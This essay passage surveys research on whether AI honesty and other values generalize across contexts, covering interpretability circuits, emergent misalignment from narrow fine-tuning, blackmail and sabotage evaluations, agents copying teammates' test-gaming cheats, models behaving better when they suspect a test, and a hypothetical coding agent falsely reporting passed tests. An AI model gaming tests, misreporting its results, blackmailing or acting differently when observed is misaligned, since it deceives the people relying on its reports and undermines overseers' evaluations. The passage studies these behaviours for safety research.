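How well a circuit predicts behavior in new formats also depends on which problems researchers use to find it. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues found one circuit from digit problems the model had solved and another from those it had got wrong. Loading on the first circuit correlated with correctness in the worded formats at 0.30 to 0.38, compared with −0.05 to 0.11 for the second. The second circuit came from only 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the first, so it may also have been noisier. Still, a developer who wants to trace honesty into a new context should probably start from a context where the model is reliably honest.

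### Do a model's internals add to its outputs?

Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate how uncertain it is. One measure is *entropy*, which is close to zero when one continuation has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over many. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with entropy and three other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B, and divided up the variation in correctness that each accounted for:

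| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on the numeric circuit | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Entropy before the answer | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Loading added some information in all three languages, but entropy did at least as well and is much easier to compute. Loading still matched or beat two probes the researchers had trained to recognize correct answers. On digit problems, those probes ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one more than nine times in ten.

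A second study was more favorable to internal evidence. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on five tasks after they changed the inputs. One task asks whether an item costs between two amounts. A model can solve it by checking the price against the lower limit and then the upper one, and earlier research had located where a model represents such intermediate results. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

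Their best method takes an intermediate result the model computed for a new prompt and inserts it into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model now gives the same answer it gave to the new prompt, the intermediate result is still affecting the output in the usual way, and the method predicts that this answer is correct. On familiar inputs, the method predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence did, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, it was clearly better than confidence or ordinary probes, and it raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

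The two studies may disagree about confidence because Huang and colleagues tracked particular steps in a known solution, while De Varda and colleagues tracked a set of neurons without knowing what the neurons compute. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If that difference explains the disagreement, knowing what a shared mechanism does is more useful than knowing that some neurons are the same. For honesty, that would mean finding the step where the model compares its draft report with the test log, which nobody has done yet.

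### Training one value and measuring the others

Liu and colleagues studied values directly, but focused on the effects of training. They asked which of a model's other values change when developers train it to hold one value, and whether anyone can predict those changes beforehand.

The researchers drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the writer hopes for praise. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four base models either to imitate good answers or to favor the better of two. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, and gave each copy an alignment score between 0 and 1 for every value.

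The *generalization score* compares a model's alignment with a value before training (a) and after it (a′):

if alignment rises: (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

if alignment falls: (a′ − a) / a

Suppose training a model to give honest feedback raises its score for admitting mistakes from 0.6 to 0.8. The generalization score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. If the score had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, the result would be −0.3/0.6, or −0.5, because falls are divided by the starting score. An older version of the measure divided both rises and falls by the gap to 1, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 counted as −7, and a few results like that can distort a whole comparison.

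Training on one value often changed others. In the preference-trained copies of Qwen-3-8B, the trained value had an average score of 0.33, and the other values moved by 0.18 on average, some up and some down.

To predict these changes, the researchers represented each value in several ways. They embedded a short written description of it, which means they turned the description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They also embedded example answers that upheld or violated the value, and computed a direction from the model's activations on those answers. They then measured how similar the values were to each other and correlated those similarities with the generalization scores.

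| How the values were compared | Correlation with generalization |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Text of example answers | roughly 0.30 to 0.37 |
| Best activation-based methods | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.89 |

The highest possible score for predicting the effects of training from similarity is below 1, because the similarity between two traits is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not. For example, training on honesty might raise tact by 0.1 while training on tact raises honesty by 0.4, and a single similarity figure can't match both.

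Most of the improvement over the descriptions came from looking at behavior. The example answers raised the correlation from 0.05 to about 0.35, and the activations added only about another 0.10. Squaring the correlations suggests that the answers explain roughly 12% of the variation and the activations roughly 20%. The program that embedded the answers was small and general-purpose, so a better one might narrow the gap. Looking inside the model doesn't always help, since a method that compared changes in the model's weights generally did worse than the text of the answers.

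The pattern of which values changed together was similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76. This is more encouraging than the contrast between Gemma and Llama on sycophancy. It suggests that developers can learn something about one model's values from another's, although the models came from only two families and had much the same training data.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models stick to their trained values more reliably under pressure when those values are related. They trained 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B, each on a different set of six values, and defined a set's *coherence* as the average cosine similarity over its 15 pairs of values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated one of the trained values, as though the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. A robust model returns to its values instead of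 continuing to violate them. For the test-reporting model, the inserted reply might be that all 40 tests had passed.

Sets of values that were more coherent, as measured by similarity inside the model, produced more robust models, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence measured from written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12 with robustness, which could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't show that coherence caused the robustness, because the coherent sets may have contained values that are easier to keep under pressure.

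### How narrow training spreads harm

Bad behavior can also spread from one context to another, as it did in the original case of emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming.

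The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a set of 48 they had registered in advance. When the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code. (Nadaf did not see this difference in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.)

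*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, then steered with the 1,000 that had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. In their experiments, the increase in this feature's activity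 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens that character. The same character would also recommend robbing a bank. On this account, the behavior carries over because the same feature contributes to both answers.

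Like the "desperate" direction, the toxic persona feature doesn't fully determine what the misbehavior looks like. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each training dataset also activated its own mix of such features and led to a different pattern of misbehavior.

In some cases the feature was an earlier sign of misalignment than the behavioral test. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was 0%. The score rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Similarly, a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception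 and sabotage of oversight. The researchers had chosen the feature because it controlled misbehavior they already knew about, so these results don't show that they could have found the feature without a behavioral test.

### Is it the same mechanism each time?

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in models that had been fine-tuned separately, and used directions from some models to suppress misalignment in others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same attention heads contribute to these directions in different models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they identified the five heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of the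 five were the same in all three copies.

They then replaced the output of those five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The figures are rates of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No change | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
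| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, though more than half of the medical misalignment remained. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The answers in the table came from only nine prompts. All three copies also started from the same model, so some sharing was to be expected.

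Nadaf looked for the shared mechanism before any harmful training. He gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences lay largely in the same small set of directions.

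Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior in its training data, so this result can't show that the directions specifically cause the behavior to spread. Nadaf has better evidence from adding the directions to the original model, which then gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time without any harmful training.

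A model can represent villains without acting like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced persona features in four open models to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. Perhaps stories teach a model what villains do, while villainous answers to users' questions also teach it to act like one. This would fit the earlier distinction between features for describing desperation and features for acting on it.

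Emergent misalignment also spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations recorded before harmful fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers to individual questions would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. When a test question's activations overlapped more with those for the training questions, fine-tuning shifted both in more similar directions. This pattern was much clearer in a middle layer than in the last one, and the experiments used only 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Still, the results suggest that developers could estimate in advance which situations a round of training is likely to affect.

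### Shared features spread faults as well as virtues

If one honesty feature serves both the chat assistant and the coding agent, training the agent to name failed tests could also make the chat assistant more honest. But rewarding the agent for reports that sound successful might weaken the shared feature, and the chat assistant might then start advising developers not to tell clients about failed tests. If the two contexts had separate mechanisms, the damage would be more likely to stay in the coding agent. A shared mechanism can help a value carry over to new contexts, but it can also make the value more vulnerable to bad training in any one of them.

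Repairs can also carry over to new situations. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, although the new data had nothing to do with code. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy they had repaired with secure code, so the repair carried over better to its general behavior than to its coding.

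Other repairs have been less complete. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models misaligned, and then retrained them on the right answers. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on the worst of ten answers to each question. It fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the largest model, but only from 0.71 to 0.43 on average across all three sizes. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have overestimated the repair's success.

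### From sums to test reports

None of these experiments measured how much mechanism a chat assistant and a coding agent share, then used that measurement to predict the agent's honesty. The arithmetic results come from a task with one right answer and from models without post-training, the stage where developers try to instill values. De Varda and colleagues also say they have no theory of why overlap predicts generalization or when it should stop doing so, which makes it hard to say whether their correlations should hold for honesty.

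The research on emergent misalignment is closer to the question because it covers broad behavior and includes larger models such as GPT-4o, though these are now well behind the best. But a model that recommends bank robbery is easy to catch. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, since they already knew what the misbehavior was, an automated grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. An agent that occasionally overstates its test results after months of ordinary post-training would be much harder to study.

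Researchers could adapt the arithmetic method to study reports of test results. They would give the chat assistant two logs that are identical except that 37 of 40 tests passed in the first and all 40 passed in the second, and find the neurons that make it prefer "three tests failed" after reading the first. Then they would measure the loading on those neurons each time the coding agent writes a report, and check whether low loading predicts false reports.

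De Varda and colleagues dropped any problem to which the model gave the same answer in both versions. That step would have to change, because it would exclude the cases the company most needs to catch, where an agent reports success regardless of what the log shows. The researchers would have to compare the model's preference between two fixed reports instead of using the reports it wrote. They would also need to check that the neurons do more than respond to the number of passes, because a dishonest agent can read that number too.

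## What can consistent behavior show on its own?

If a model tells a client that all 40 tests passed when three failed, the client suffers the same loss whether the false report came from a weak honesty feature, a copied summary line or a simple mistake. Safety depends on what the model does, and behavioral tests measure that directly. They also don't require a theory of the network's internals, so an outside evaluator can run them on a closed model through the interface customers use.

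A behavioral test covers the whole network. Researchers who study a single honesty feature can miss a later component that cancels its effect. A developer who compares the model's final report with the log avoids this problem, because the report reflects everything the network did to produce it.

Findings about internals also get much of their credibility from behavior. Researchers call something an honesty feature because changing it changes how honestly the model answers. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says his team neglected this kind of check in the first half of 2024. It worked on improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how well they could reconstruct a model's activations, and he doubts that he learned much. The team made progress when it tried the autoencoders on tasks with checkable results. They were good at suggesting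 unexpected explanations for a model's behavior, but simple probes and steering were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

So there is a good case for putting behavior first, but a developer can observe behavior only in the situations it tests.

### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model misreports its results in a fraction p of its jobs. If the jobs are independent, the chance that it reports honestly in all of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher p. A developer who finds no false reports in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

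To get the limit for any number of tests, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the company's forty honest reports, it gives an upper limit of 7.5%. This is higher than the failure chance of about 2% that Laplace's rule gave for the same record, because that was a best estimate.

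Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. To get the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 clean results, and a popular model may write millions of reports. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* acknowledges that a released model handles far more queries than any developer can test, so some harmful behavior could be too rare for anyone to notice before release.

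Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from a suite of scenarios in which a model could advance its own goals by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Half the prompts let the model reason at length before answering. It acted deceptively twice without that reasoning and never with it. For the 26,000 prompts with reasoning, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 8,700 on the rate of deception.

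That figure is probably too optimistic, because the rule assumes the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 10 scenarios and makes 30 versions of each by changing names and numbers. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the 300 tests are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the limit is 26% instead of 1%. Anthropic's prompts came from a collection of handbuilt settings, so they probably amount to far fewer than 26,000 independent tests.

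The rule also assumes that the tests come from the same pool as the jobs the model will do later. The agent that copies the summary line might report success whenever the test program crashes. If 1 job in 500 involves a crash, there is a 55% chance that 300 randomly chosen jobs include none. In that case the agent has a perfect record, and the developer concludes that it fails in less than 1% of jobs, which is correct because the true rate is 0.2%.

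Now the company moves the agent to an overloaded server, where crashes raise its failure rate to 50%. The developer's arithmetic was correct, but the 1% limit applied to a pool of jobs the agent no longer does, just as 300 green pieces of jadeite put no limit on how often nephrite is another color.

### A hundred models with the same score

Researchers clearly demonstrated this problem before chat assistants existed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a small language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that gave the answer.

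The 100 copies behaved like the same model on a standard test with sentences from the same pool as the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences for which a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so even the best copies had learned the grammar only partly.

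The copies performed fairly consistently in five of the six broad categories of special sentences. They diverged on unfamiliar material only where their strategies led to different answers.

Later work found traces of these strategies in the weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gradually blended the weights of one trained model into those of another. For some pairs, the blended model worked well throughout, while for others it became much worse partway. This sorted the models into clusters. On the sentence task, one cluster behaved as though each sentence were an unordered bag of words, while another relied on syntax. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the 100 BERT copies by accuracy on the hard sentences gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by how well their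 weights blend.

The experiment is still relevant to today's models, even though they are much larger than BERT and have no trouble with sentences about doctors and lawyers. A company typically releases one model from one main training run, and it can't tell from a high score which of the possible strategies that run produced.

McCoy and colleagues found the problem in BERT with a purely behavioral test. It worked because they had guessed which shortcut the models might be using. A large random sample of ordinary sentences would have been much less informative.

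### Practicing for the test

Developers can also make a good test useless by training a model on something too similar to it. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, for example, training on similar scenarios lowered misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer.

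Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received some of this lookalike training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no lookalike training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, but it is consistent with the experimental results.

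Some training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. They did not design the stories around blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

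The quality of the reasoning also mattered in the chats where the model advised a person with an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer in those chats, then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests instead of about 1%. They think the rewritten answers taught the model to reason about ethics, not just to pick the right action, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

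What a low score shows therefore depends on how the model was trained. If it was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, a score of zero shows mainly that it learned from those examples. If it was trained only on stories and on giving people advice, the test is still unfamiliar, and a score of zero is some evidence of how the model will behave in other unfamiliar situations. An outside evaluator who doesn't know what was in the training data can't tell which case applies.

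Small details of a test can also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A business that sells the model under its own brand name could therefore see more misbehavior than expected from tests that call it Claude. Kutasov and colleagues write that even Opus 4.5's score of 0%, the best possible result on these tests, doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

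### The same agent alone and in a team

In each of these examples, developers could have suspected that the untested situation was different, but sometimes the change looks harmless. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested coding agents alone and in teams and got nearly opposite results.

Each agent received a programming problem with a test that checked for a wrong value, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or dishonestly by making its code return the wrong value.

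When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same type in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw only honest work in the file, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. The agents' weights and the rule against cheating were the same in all these cases.

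Even a single sentence in the instructions made a large difference to how often agents cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no other agent do so. Among agents on a team whose file was empty and whose instructions left the sentence out, only 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. One is that an accepted cheat may act as permission. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports this. The other is that a cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. This fits the finding that most agents copied a cheat even when the file marked it as rejected. Both effects probably contribute.

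The influence seems to depend largely on what is in the current conversation. In one condition, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the shared file. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. So a developer who tests each agent in a new conversation, as most do, may never see the behavior.

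Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.6% on its failure rate. But most of Vaid's conditions used 14 problems six times each, and if the model always treats a given problem the same way, the limit is closer to 19%. The result also may not extend to other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

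Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real teams. But they show that an agent's record of honest work when alone can be a very poor guide to how it behaves alongside other agents. For the model that will approve releases overnight, it would matter whether it can read other agents' approvals and whether any of those were wrong.

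### When the model suspects a test

Even a test that closely resembles real use can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one set of 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, it never did, but it remarked on signs of a test more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the suspicion mattered, researchers at Anthropic weakened internal signals related to it. The model then misbehaved in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, depending on which signal they weakened. Equally strong changes in random directions caused no misbehavior, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The misbehavior rate was still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of roughly 11%, and it stayed at zero in a set of scenarios about financial crime. Recognizing the test seems to explain only part of the model's good behavior.

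These results give a numerical example of the problem of pools. With no failures in 100 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. The rate rose well above that once the model was less suspicious. At best, the limit applied to situations that the model finds suspicious, which are presumably rare in ordinary use.

Outside evaluators had similar trouble. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more honest when its reasoning mentioned a test. Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that refused to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

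However, a result can still be useful when the model mentions a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognize a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. Developers have to measure the effect for each model.

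Anthropic also measured how similarly a model behaves when an auditor repeats much the same conversation, and Sonnet 4.5 behaved much more consistently than its predecessors. Anthropic took this as some extra reason to expect the test results to hold in outside use. That inference seems weak, because the repeated conversations were all part of the audit, and a model that recognizes audits could behave very consistently in them. Anthropic itself notes that greater consistency would also make a model better at pursuing a bad goal across many separate conversations.

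### Backups and separate mechanisms

Behavioral tests usually can't show how many mechanisms keep a model honest, but the number affects how its honesty might fail. Having several mechanisms can make a value weaker or stronger, depending on which situations each one covers.

Suppose each mechanism has an independent 10% chance of breaking when something changes, such as an update to the model or a new tool. If the chat and the coding agent share one mechanism, there is a 10% chance that both become dishonest. If each context has its own mechanism, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If both contexts share two mechanisms, and either is enough to keep the model honest, the model becomes dishonest only if both break, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

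| Arrangement | At least one context fails | Both contexts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | 10% | 10% |
| A separate mechanism for each context | 19% | 1% |
| Two backups, both available in each context | 1% | 1% |

Separate mechanisms make at least one failure more likely than a shared mechanism does, but they make failure in every context less likely. The average number of contexts that fail is 0.2 in both cases. Which arrangement is better depends on the use. A company that can quickly notice and replace a faulty coding agent may prefer separate mechanisms. If a single false report overnight could do serious damage, the 19% chance of at least one failure matters more. That chance grows with the number of contexts, reaching 65% with ten contexts and ten mechanisms.

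Separate mechanisms also require more testing. If one mechanism serves both contexts, 300 clean tests from either context or both give a limit of 1% for that mechanism. If there are two mechanisms and the developer splits the tests evenly, the limit is 2% for each. If all 300 took place in the chat, there is no limit for the coding agent.

The 1% figure for backups is right only if the two mechanisms break independently, which is doubtful for parts of one network that came from the same training. Suppose that something breaks both at once in 5% of cases, and that otherwise each breaks independently about 5.3% of the time. Each mechanism still has a 10% chance of breaking overall, but the chance that both break is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. Rewarding reports that sound successful could easily break both at once, since it would weaken any mechanism that leads the agent to admit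 failures.

Backups can also hide damage. If an agent both checks the log and copies the summary line, it will still report accurately after an update destroys its ability to check the log. But its chance of failing at the next change will have risen from 1% to 10%. Deleting the summary line in some of the tests would reveal the loss.

### One rhythm, many circuits

For decades, biologists have studied a case in which different mechanisms produce similar behavior. The pyloric circuit, a group of 13 neurons in a crab's stomach wall, drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Three types of cell in the circuit fire in a fixed, repeating order. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to circuits like this one, such as connection strength, differ two- to sixfold between animals.

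The rhythm itself varies much less. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the circuits of 346 crabs under normal conditions, the timing of the rhythm typically varied by only about 10% between animals. As with the BERT copies, different internal arrangements produced much the same result.

Heat reveals the differences. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the neurons that set the pace and slowly warmed them. At moderate temperatures, the pace rose smoothly and the neurons stayed active for the same share of each cycle. Above 23 °C, some sped up, others slowed down, and many stopped.

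*How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) gives another example, from crabs that had lived through the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012. The crabs' rhythm was entirely normal at low temperatures, but in the four preparations described, it lasted to much higher temperatures than the researchers had ever seen, in one case failing only at 36 °C. Recordings under ordinary conditions would not have indicated this heat tolerance.

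These comparisons involve animals that differ in many ways at once. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) built circuits that differed mainly in mechanism. They used a computer to create artificial connections between pairs of crab neurons, so that each neuron suppressed the other and the two fired in turn. They adjusted one setting to choose what made the neurons switch. In "release" circuits, the active neuron weakens until it can no longer suppress the other. In "escape" circuits, the suppressed neuron recovers until it fires and silences the active one.

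The two kinds of circuit can produce such similar firing patterns that telling them apart without disturbing them is practically impossible. Their responses to stress were very different:

- When the researchers warmed the circuits from 10 °C to 20 °C, 9 of 15 release circuits stopped working. Escape circuits kept a steady rhythm, at least when their two neurons were well matched.
- When the researchers changed the strength of the artificial currents, the escape circuits were the fragile ones. They worked only if two of the currents were in close balance, while release circuits tolerated a wide range.

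So neither mechanism is more robust in all conditions. The release circuits failed in the heat when the artificial currents stayed fixed, but both kinds of circuit kept going when the researchers made those currents stronger and faster as the temperature rose, as they tend to become in living neurons.

Each crab has its own circuit, so a group of crabs is more like McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT than like one model with several mechanisms. A heat wave that stops the rhythm in some crabs will leave it intact in others. But a company's copies of a released model all have the same weights, so a condition that makes one copy misreport its tests is likely to affect all of them.

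The crab experiments also suggest testing with more than one kind of stress. Escape looked like the safer design when the circuits were warmed but the less safe one when the currents were varied, so either test alone would have been misleading. A company that tests its agent by crashing the test program should add other kinds of stress, such as a teammate's false report that a reviewer has accepted, or a manager who has already told the client that everything passed. The company could easily learn more from a few dozen tests like these than from another 300 ordinary jobs, though they can only target weaknesses that somebody has thought of.

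## How certain is a finding that two contexts share a feature?

Suppose a developer also looks inside the model and finds what seems to be a single honesty feature operating in both the chat and the coding agent. The finding could be wrong because, depending on the data and the method, the developer can mistake two separate mechanisms for one, or one for two.

### Many explanations for one small network

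A network can have more than one circuit for a task, although researchers often write about "the circuit." In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could try every possible circuit. It has two inputs, each roughly 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It learned to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

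They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each of those 85 by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if a researcher counts any activation above 0.25 as "on", but "and" if the cutoff is 0.75.

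Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for neurons that carry out their steps. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The researchers tested each match with *interchange interventions*, replacing the activations for one step with those from a run on different inputs and checking whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the neurons.

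If language models are similar, a developer who looks for an honesty circuit in a chat and again in a coding agent could find two different circuits even though the model works the same way in both. A developer who hopes for one circuit in both contexts could also keep trying candidates until one fits.

Many explanations can fit XOR because it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit interpretations in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Language models are enormous and also do many things, so it's hard to guess which effect is stronger in them.

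Redundant pathways can also mislead researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that when several pathways are each sufficient for a behavior, disabling one may change nothing. So if a developer removes the honesty feature from the coding agent and its reports stay accurate, the feature may still normally contribute to them.

### When the method solves the task

An interchange intervention needs a way to match an algorithm's steps to a network's activations. Researchers usually match each step to particular neurons or directions, but they could use a complicated formula that mixes all the activations in a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the formula is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs some fairly mild assumptions,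 chiefly that no layer loses information about the input.

They then tried this on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm they looked for checks the order in which the names appear and picks a name accordingly. With a second neural network as the formula, they matched this algorithm to language models with random weights, and the interventions worked 100% of the time. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the formula must have been doing it. The activations still contained the whole sentence in scrambled form, so a flexible enough formula could compute the order of the names and find activations that would produce the right answer.

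A developer could make the same mistake by training one flexible formula to find an "honesty variable" in both chats and agent reports. The formula might appear to find the variable in both contexts even if they have nothing in common inside the model.

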